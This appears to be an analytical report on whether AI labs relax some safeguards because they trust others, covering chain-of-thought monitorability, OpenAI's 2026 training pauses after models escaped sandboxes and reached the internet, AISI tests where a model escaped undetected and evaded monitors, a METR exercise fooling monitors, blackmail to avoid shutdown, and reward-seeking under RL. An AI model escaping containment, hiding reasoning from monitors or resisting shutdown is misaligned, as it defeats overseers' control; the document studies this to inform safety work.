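A lab is substituting one safeguard for another only if it cuts or skips some other check because it can read its models' reasoning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents show that both companies rely on readable reasoning to some degree. Substitution requires such reliance, but the reliance alone doesn't prove that either company dropped a check because of it.

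OpenAI is more explicit about relying on the chain of thought. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reproduces the company's May announcement, which called reasoning monitors "a key layer of defense". In November, OpenAI researchers described monitorability as "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to justify going ahead with an activity (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). They noted that a developer can also monitor a model's actions or internal activity, but that OpenAI had so far relied on the chain of thought as well.

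Anthropic was more cautious in April. It wrote that reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. But Mythos Preview does better on complex tasks when it reasons in writing, and Anthropic had found no sign that it could reliably disguise that reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model should therefore be much worse at carrying out a complicated harmful task secretly than openly. It used this argument, along with other evidence, to support its conclusion that the overall risk was very low.

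By August, this argument was central to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Its section on misalignment starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepted that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence includes tests of how well models reason without writing and whether they can avoid mentioning things in their reasoning. Redwood was right that Anthropic did not rely much on reading the chain of thought to catch bad intentions, but Anthropic did rely on its models needing to write their reasoning down.

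The closest thing to substitution comes from an outside test in which readable reasoning made up for a weakness in the other monitoring. In June 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

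METR's conclusion is reasonable if models have to plan in writing. It could also make strengthening the other monitors seem less urgent, which would be substitution. However, there is no public evidence that Anthropic left those monitors unchanged for this reason.

Most of the public evidence suggests that the labs were adding safeguards. Anthropic said in April that its monitoring and alignment tests had improved since Opus 4.6. After cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release testing had failed to predict, Anthropic added tests for the behaviour involved. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz explains that the company's claims still implied a very low risk, but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

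A lab that is adding safeguards might still add fewer than it would if it could not read its models' reasoning. Regular risk reports could make this easier to check. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York require frontier developers to report on risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It recommends that the reports include tests of covert reasoning. A developer could also list the checks it would need if the reasoning stopped being informative. If it had never built one of those checks, or had dropped it, the reason may be that it was relying on the reasoning instead.

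### Monitoring becomes harder

On 2 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

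凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result from any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

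AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64 percent of all rounds, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of them. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

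These results make it riskier to rely on readable reasoning in place of other safeguards. Monitors that watch only actions are missing more, which makes the reasoning more useful to monitor, but models can also do more without writing their reasoning down. Leaving the reasoning ungraded would not stop this. In their November study, the OpenAI researchers found that better pretraining and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. RL and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers cautioned that both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

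A lab could therefore relax a safeguard for good reason and find a year later that the reason no longer holds. Suppose a model attempts 100 harmful actions and the monitor performs as GPT-4o did in 2025, missing 40 without access to the model's reasoning and 5 with it. Suppose also that human reviewers catch half of what the monitor misses.

| Monitor | Harm that gets past, with reviewers | Harm that gets past, without reviewers |
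|---|---|---|
| Sees actions only | 20 | 40 |
| Also reads informative reasoning | 2.5 | 5 |

If the lab starts reading the reasoning and dismisses the reviewers, 5 harmful actions get through, down from 20. Dismissing the reviewers looks justified, because the offset fraction is only about 0.14 and the lab is much safer than before. But if the next model's reasoning is useless to the monitor, 40 get through, twice as many as before the lab made either change, without anyone having made a new decision to accept more risk.

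A lab can avoid this by testing monitorability again for each new model and bringing the reviewers back if it has fallen. To do so, the lab would need a record of why it let them go and enough time to replace them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI organisations, recommended using reasoning monitors alongside existing safety methods, because the monitors might not stay useful. Jordan Taylor, who worked on a May 2026 AISI report, described the oversight available at the time as "Not great, not terrible". The report recommended investing in newer methods of oversight as a fallback.

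## OpenAI's training pauses and the revision of safety policies

OpenAI paused parts of its training for safety reasons twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for up to eleven days in September. It published enough about the following months for outsiders to track its reinforcement learning, monitoring and releases separately. As far as the public can tell, it mostly tightened its safeguards after the pauses. The clearest example of OpenAI relying on one safeguard and doing without others came before the pauses, in the test that led to the first one.

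### A looser policy in April 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes High and Critical risk levels. The company revised it in April 2025 so that it could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It said it would not do so lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Critics were already accusing the company of lowering its standards to release models faster.

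OpenAI justified this change by citing what rivals might do, not any precaution it had taken in training. If it had announced a new data filter a month earlier, outsiders might have wrongly blamed the filter for the looser policy. The clause allows OpenAI to do roughly what players did in the simulated AI race, where they copied their rivals' unsafe choices. But it only permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards, and OpenAI did not invoke it in its announcements about its new model in August and September 2026.

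The framework also contained a stricter promise that if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) explains. The promise was voluntary, and OpenAI's managers had much of the say over how to apply it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

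### The test that went wrong in July

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026) reports that the models were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected a sandbox to contain them, which means that OpenAI substituted one safeguard for others. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was then using for its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

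OpenAI also reduced the safeguards to test the full extent of the models' hacking abilities, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The test had to leave out safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, because a model that refuses does not show how well it can hack. But OpenAI could have kept monitors that only alert staff, since these do not affect a model's abilities.

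A lab that switched off a monitor because it had filtered the training data would be reasoning in the same way as one that removed safeguards because it had sandboxed a test, although a sandbox is not quite a precautionary training choice. The harm depends on how well the remaining safeguard works. Suppose the usual safeguards alone would let one in 10 dangerous attempts succeed, and the lab replaces them with a sandbox. If the sandbox and the usual safeguards would have failed independently, the results are as follows.

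| How often the sandbox fails | Attempts that succeed with both | Attempts that succeed with the sandbox alone | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, as the lab believes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10, because the model is a better hacker than expected | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 |

In the first row, the lab keeps most of the benefit of its sandbox even though removing the safeguards makes success ten times as likely, but in the second row it keeps none. These figures are invented, though the mistake in the second row resembles one that OpenAI has admitted. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks.

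### The sequence from July to November

OpenAI's main public decisions over the following months were these.

| Date in 2026 | RL and other training | Monitoring | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to early August | Two-week pause in RL for models intended for release | Focused on internal use and the largest RL runs | |
| 7 August | Pause in work on the new model Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Extended to all work by Astra agents | |
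| 18 August | Largest planned RL run still on hold | Required for all RL and testing with tools, for the strongest models | Astra delayed |
| 28 August | Large run restarted | | |
| 3 September | | Extended to customers' use of Astra with tools | GPT-6 Astra released |
| 20 September to 1 October | Second pause, then training resumed without live internet access | | Always-on agents based on Astra added to its safety documentation |
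| 5 November | | | GPT-6 Cyber introduced |
| 18 November | | Covers all internal use with tools and most other use | |

### RL during the first pause

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns.

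On 7 August, while much of this work was under way, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules, and later moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems before other work.

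OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. The run was meant for future versions of Astra, so the pause did not by itself delay the version OpenAI was about to release. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Postponing a run does not necessarily make it smaller. OpenAI has not published the large run's planned size or its size after the restart, so we do not know whether it reduced its RL budget. It may have lengthened the run to make up for lost time. A plan dated before July would show which of these happened.

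### Expanded monitoring

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal use of its strongest models and its largest RL runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. It did not monitor every other training run or use of a model with tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all RL and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. It monitored all use of Astra with tools.

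In the new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

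By November, OpenAI could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds start only when the order is given, so if the August targets still applied and staff used all the time allowed, an agent could continue for about an hour after the monitor first detected a problem. The company has partly addressed this delay by stopping a job automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

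OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. If the monitor covered all the activity in a 30-day training run and the company added no processors, the run would take 36 days. Real runs also include work that the monitor does not cover, so the delay would be shorter. But it would recur with every run, much as the electronic logs take up truckers' time every day. A team that wanted to recover time could look for activity it no longer needed to monitor, and people outside the company might not notice.

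### The release of Astra

OpenAI delayed Astra's release while it strengthened and tested its protections. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached Critical and that it considered the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Formally classifying Astra as Critical therefore caused little or no further delay.

This may have been consistent with the framework. OpenAI had been preparing since at least 7 August for the possibility that Astra was Critical, and its promise to halt applied only until it had specified suitable safeguards. But the company decided both how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders could see how long the delay lasted but had no way to judge whether it was long enough.

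Some of OpenAI's test results support the release. In a test of attempts to bypass restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In another test, based on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials when its usual protections were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first.

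Astra was harder to monitor, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded by monitoring all customer use of Astra with tools, a stronger safeguard than it had used for earlier releases. This may not help staff catch more misbehaviour, though, if the monitor misses a larger share of it.

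OpenAI partly relied on Astra's better behaviour when it discussed this weakness. It noted that the worrying results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. This is a reasonable argument for the release, but a lab might later cite good behaviour in tests to justify reducing monitoring. OpenAI did not do so in September. It wrote that the results made it more important to develop other ways of checking a model's alignment.

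### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large RL run under stricter rules, another agent reached the public internet during training. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models.

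While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines. The company now thought developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve. The guidelines cover technical safeguards and how staff should run the training and investigate incidents.

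The September incident shows why safety cases could help to prevent unjustified substitution. Staff had written down the assumption that a model could not reach the internet, so they could recognise that part of the case for continuing had failed. A lab that dropped a safeguard without recording why might not know when to bring it back. But a safety case can also make substitution look more rigorous than it is, because a clear argument may still rest on a wrong estimate of what a sandbox can contain.

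OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It kept the models off the live internet and trained them on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until it considers its safeguards good enough to prevent unauthorised actions online. Because that judgement is its own, it could lift the restriction when safety has improved or when training offline has become too inconvenient. A published test for lifting the restriction would make it easier to tell which reason applied.

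OpenAI also used its own models to look for weaknesses in its training systems. After July, it had reduced the number of connections a model might use to reach the internet but kept some for services such as logging and identity checks. Its testing agents found flaws in nearly all of these services that gave them limited internet access. The company then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. METR and Redwood Research reported in late October that they had found several more vulnerabilities.

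In July, OpenAI relied on isolation to make other safeguards unnecessary. In November, it concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). By then it was also using monitoring, and the combination was considerably expensive.

### Possible relaxation after the pauses

OpenAI restarted the large RL run because it had put stronger safeguards in place, but it had already planned the run. If the run resumed at its original size, the safeguards made the planned training safer without an offsetting increase in capability. If OpenAI enlarged the run because it trusted the new safeguards, it acted like the lab in Trammell's model, which responds to greater safety by choosing more capability, and part of the safeguards' benefit may have been lost.

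OpenAI also kept launching products. On 29 September, during the second pause, it added a section to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, five weeks after training resumed. There is no sign that OpenAI brought either launch forward to recover income lost through the pauses, although a company might do this with models it had already finished. Continuing to sell a finished model was also consistent with the pause, which applied to models in development, including some that had not completed their safety training.

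OpenAI announced in advance that it would loosen some controls. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more inconvenience at launch than it wanted in the long run, and it planned to adjust them so that they interrupted legitimate work less often. It also planned to give more people access to advanced features. Reducing a monitor's false alarms on harmless tasks does not necessarily add risk. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know both how many harmful actions the adjusted monitor missed and how many interruptions it avoided.

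OpenAI reported that it had delayed Astra and added pre-release tests, including the one based on the July incident. This public evidence suggests that OpenAI did not shorten its testing to recover lost time, but ruling out that some other test became shorter would require the original schedule.

### The effect of the incidents

The case is a poor test of risk compensation because the pauses followed incidents that made the danger look greater. People who take more risks when they feel safe should take fewer when they are frightened. Risk compensation would therefore predict OpenAI's expanded monitoring after July, so the expansion does not refute the idea that a successful precaution would make the company less careful. A better test would be a precaution that OpenAI adopted during a calm period and then believed had worked.

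OpenAI disputed part of this explanation. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described them as part of a broader tightening of standards for more capable models. Astra's hacking abilities were a separate reason for caution. But OpenAI's own account begins with restrictions it imposed immediately after the incident, and a new breach led directly to the second pause. Without the incidents, OpenAI would probably have paused later or more narrowly.

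Most of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, which benefits if the public believes it responded well. It has disclosed some unflattering facts, such as Astra's lower monitorability and the flaws its testing agents found. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood provided some outside evidence, but the further vulnerabilities they found concern the strength of the containment and do not establish how OpenAI chose its RL budget or release dates.

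OpenAI described its safeguards in November, only four months after the July incident. Uber's fatal crash came about five months after the company removed its second operators, and NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals over several years. If safeguards stay strong because people remember an incident, they are most likely to weaken after a long period without another one. By then, OpenAI's managers will have paid for monitoring through many more training runs and may have seen rivals release better products.

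In August, OpenAI said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. The new version could make the company's recent practices permanent, but it could also drop the promise to halt at Critical or widen the clause about rivals. Comparing those two passages with their April 2025 wording would be a simple way to see whether the months of tightening had led to a stricter policy.

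### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example in August. It said its safety guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither had stopped development altogether.

Anthropic treated its existing protections as a reason not to pause, in effect substituting one safeguard for another. This could be justified, since a company whose models are well contained gains less from stopping their training than one whose models have just broken out. But the argument depends on how well the company understands its guardrails, and Anthropic had recently had security incidents of its own. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's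 office, mentions disclosures about AI systems from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

Anthropic's August risk report expressed less confidence than this reply. In it, the company admitted that its tests had failed to predict those incidents, and it raised its rating of misalignment risk. This weakens the claim that existing guardrails made a pause unnecessary, though it does not prove that Anthropic should have paused. A company that did not foresee one kind of failure may not know whether its guardrails would prevent the next.

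The reply is still not evidence of offsetting. For that, Anthropic would have had to plan a pause, or at least be ready to accept one, and then drop the idea because it trusted its guardrails. It might have kept training even without the guardrails, for fear of losing ground to OpenAI. The company was also adding tests and improving its monitoring at the time, so its trust in some safeguards had not led it to neglect all the others.

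### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, much as OpenAI had, to pause development if it discovered certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic "dialed back that language" in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By August, it was developing new benchmarks to account for recent advances in hacking.

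Weakening a promise relaxes a company's policy even if the company never has to act on the promise. The change counts as offsetting, however, only if it resulted from an earlier precaution, as it would if Anthropic had decided that better monitoring made the stronger promise unnecessary. Anthropic reasoned similarly about guardrails in August, but it was discussing OpenAI's pause, six months after changing its own policy, so its remarks cannot establish why it made that change.

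Competition is a plausible alternative explanation for the change. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he would support a pause only if every competitor joined. Someone with that view has little reason to keep a promise to pause alone. Investors may have added to the pressure. Some reportedly wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, although their complaint was about his public statements, not the policy.

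The two companies' behaviour suggests that a written promise may matter. OpenAI kept its commitment to halt at Critical and paused some work when it thought Astra might have reached that level, while Anthropic weakened its commitment and did not pause. But OpenAI had also just suffered a serious incident, and two companies are too few to separate the effect of a promise from that of an incident.

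### A threshold for every lab

A lab that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals that keep going. OpenAI's proposals in autumn 2026 were partly meant to address this problem. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that safety work inside individual labs would not be enough, and called for shared standards on when to slow or stop development. He wanted governments to set common safety requirements, but said labs should begin building voluntary standards with or without official support.

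OpenAI has been more explicit about incentives in its policy papers, where it proposed combining collective action by labs with government measures that would "shift incentives" and make it easier to monitor what others were doing. These steps would be unnecessary if each lab already had enough reason to slow down on its own. A shared rule would also help OpenAI commercially, because its rivals would have to bear costs that it had already accepted. This is a reason to look closely at who would set the thresholds, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

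Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work whenever continuing posed an unacceptable risk, as it had done before, and he did not make this commitment depend on such an agreement. This is stricter in tone than the April 2025 clause, which allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements after a rival's release. Until the company publishes its revised framework, outsiders cannot tell which position it would follow if a competitor released a dangerous model that OpenAI could match only by cutting its safeguards.

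The proposal also did not specify the thresholds. OpenAI said it would later publish detailed ideas for slowing development. The White House accord of 29 September did not set thresholds for speed either.

Offsetting would depend on what kind of threshold the labs adopted. Suppose a rule lets a lab continue if its expected harm is no more than 8 units. A lab at 10 would have to reduce its risk before continuing. But a lab that had already gone from 10 to 6 by filtering its training data could lengthen its RL run or reduce its monitoring until it was back at 8. It would still comply with the rule but lose half the benefit of the filtering, an offset fraction of 0.5.

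A limit on capability or development speed would leave less room for this, as the common speed rule did in Gan's model. But it would be harder to agree on, because it could hold back a lab that had made progress on safety.

Lehane proposed that labs begin with a common standard for monitoring their models, including those they use internally. Under such a standard, a lab that had filtered its data would still have to monitor its models.

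## Alignment pretraining and a test for offsetting

A lab that filters dangerous knowledge out of its training data still has to worry about how its model will behave. Alignment pretraining tries to improve that behaviour directly by adding text about well-behaved AI systems early in training. If it works, it gives managers a more direct reason than filtering does to monitor the model less. It is also cheap, and researchers have measured its effect, so it is a good precaution to use in a test for offsetting.

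### Four models with different reading

Language models are pretrained on a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction and research papers on deception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion tokens of training text. The first, which O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained for their filtering study, was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the training text. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

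Each model then answered 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developer's goals or secretly loyal to its own. The bad option always had some appeal, such as helping the AI avoid a shutdown or gain resources. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 to test whether the documents also affected answers to questions they weren't written to match. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

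| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked almost as well on questions the documents had not covered.

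Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Much of the benefit of the good examples remained. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read good examples.

The models scored an average of 2 to 4 percentage points lower across seven tests of general ability. A lab can also add the documents late. After the further training, models trained on the documents throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for models trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end. A stage that short delays a lab very little, so if the lab relaxed its safeguards afterwards, it probably wouldn't be to make up lost time. The lab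 might still add RL to regain the lost ability.

Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent will do over hours of work with real tools. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, all far smaller than the leading models. Their later training, which they describe as simple, did not include the RL that frontier labs now use to teach reasoning, the stage most likely to undo the benefit.

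### Use by labs

Anthropic uses a similar method, but introduces the documents after most of pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude models on stories about AI systems behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants the models to have. In one test, a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvement lasted through RL.

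They also found that training a model on scenarios much like the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later Claude models did. Managers who looked only at the blackmail rate would have believed the danger was almost gone, which is the belief that leads to risk compensation.

In related work at Anthropic, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models on documents explaining the rules they should follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. The rate of harmful choices in agent tests fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Neither the documents nor the examples alone produced nearly as large a drop.

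With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to behave equally well. A lab could keep all its examples and get a safer model, or drop most of them and get a model only as safe as before. The offset fraction would be 1 if it chose the second option, which Anthropic does not seem to have done. Kutasov and colleagues describe using better fine-tuning data and more varied RL tasks alongside the documents, and credit all three with reducing misbehaviour. They do not discuss how much of the models' activity Anthropic monitors or when it releases them, so we can't tell from their account whether the documents affected those decisions.

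### How RL can undo an early stage

The benefit of such documents can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who send out trading ships according to a charter, even when another ship would be cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples were changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

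In conversation, the altered model could still describe the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before. A lab that tested its early training stage by asking the model about its values would have missed the change. Baines and colleagues also tried RL in place of fine-tuning on another model, which answered without written reasoning. In that test, the early documents raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 in the fine-tuning experiment. They caution that labs' private methods may work better than theirs.

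RL can also teach a model to act on what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it does this. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run without safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents claiming the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

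| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's behavior depended far more on its estimate of what the grader would reward. If alignment pretraining had taught it that AI systems keep their promises, enough RL might have taught it to keep them only when doing so was rewarded. But the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model. Olmo may have had too little RL for the effect to appear, or o3's training may have been unusual.

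### Why more RL could matter

A habit can spread during RL even if nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

change in the average level of a trait = covariance of *w* and *s*

Here *s* is how strongly a response shows the trait, and *w* is the factor by which a training step changes that response's probability. If responses with the trait tend to score well, training makes those responses, and so the trait, more common. In tests on a small language model, the equation closely predicted changes in how much wrong hints swayed the model's answers to arithmetic problems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), whose contributors include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a similar framework for measuring which training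 pressures make a trait more common.

Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 10 percent of its attempts, and alignment pretraining would reduce this to 1 percent. The shortcut often earns a reward, so each round of RL multiplies the odds of the model taking it by 1.5.

| Rounds of RL | Shortcut rate without the early stage | Shortcut rate with the early stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
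| 5 | 46% | 7% |
| 10 | 86% | 37% |
| 15 | 98% | 82% |

The early stage delays the shortcut by about six rounds. For a lab that planned five rounds, it would cut the rate from 46 percent to 7. But if the lab trusted the early stage to make more RL safe and doubled its RL budget, the extra RL would undo much of the early stage's effect and raise the rate to 37 percent, an offset fraction of about 0.8.

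Only the erosion caused by the extra five rounds counts as offsetting, because the rise from 1 to 7 percent would have happened under the original plan.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the RL tasks are varied enough. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found part of this pattern in real models. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, they trained models to follow a set of rules and then used RL to reward breaking them. The earlier training slowed one kind of rule-breaking but did not prevent it. Monitors also caught a smaller share of the cheating on coding tasks by these models than by the original model, so an early training stage could make a later safeguard less effective without anyone deciding to weaken it.

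Those experiments rewarded bad behaviour on purpose. A lab whose graders rarely reward it would put much less pressure on what the model learned in the early stage, which may be why Anthropic's gains lasted. However, in a single run, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that even training on unrelated material eroded good behaviour, though more slowly in a model that had first read documents about its rules. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the group behind the alignment pretraining study, explores how a model's starting point changes the effects of heavy RL. For now, a lab would have to measure the benefit again after RL.

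### What a cut in monitoring could cost

Suppose a lab's agents would take 100 harmful actions per million without alignment pretraining and 40 with it. The lab monitors 95 percent of their activity and, for simplicity, its monitor stops every harmful action it covers. Alignment pretraining should then reduce the number of undetected harmful actions from 5 per million to 2.

The lab then decides that such a well-behaved model needs less monitoring.

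| Monitoring coverage with the early stage | Undetected harmful actions per million | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.67 |
| 87.5% | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 |

At 80 percent coverage, more harm goes undetected than before the lab took the precaution. The gain disappears when coverage falls from 95 to 87.5 percent, because the unmonitored share of activity rises from 5 to 12.5 percent. That 2.5-fold increase exactly cancels a fall in harmful actions from 100 to 40.

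The saving from reduced monitoring could be modest. Based on OpenAI's estimate of how much computing power monitoring uses, cutting coverage from 95 to 80 percent would save an amount equal to 3 percent of what the agents use.

Suppose the lab estimated the 40 before RL, and RL then doubled it to 80. At 95 percent coverage, 4 harmful actions would go undetected, so the early stage would still help a little. At 90 percent, 8 would go undetected. The cut to 90 percent would have looked justified but left the lab worse off than without the early stage.

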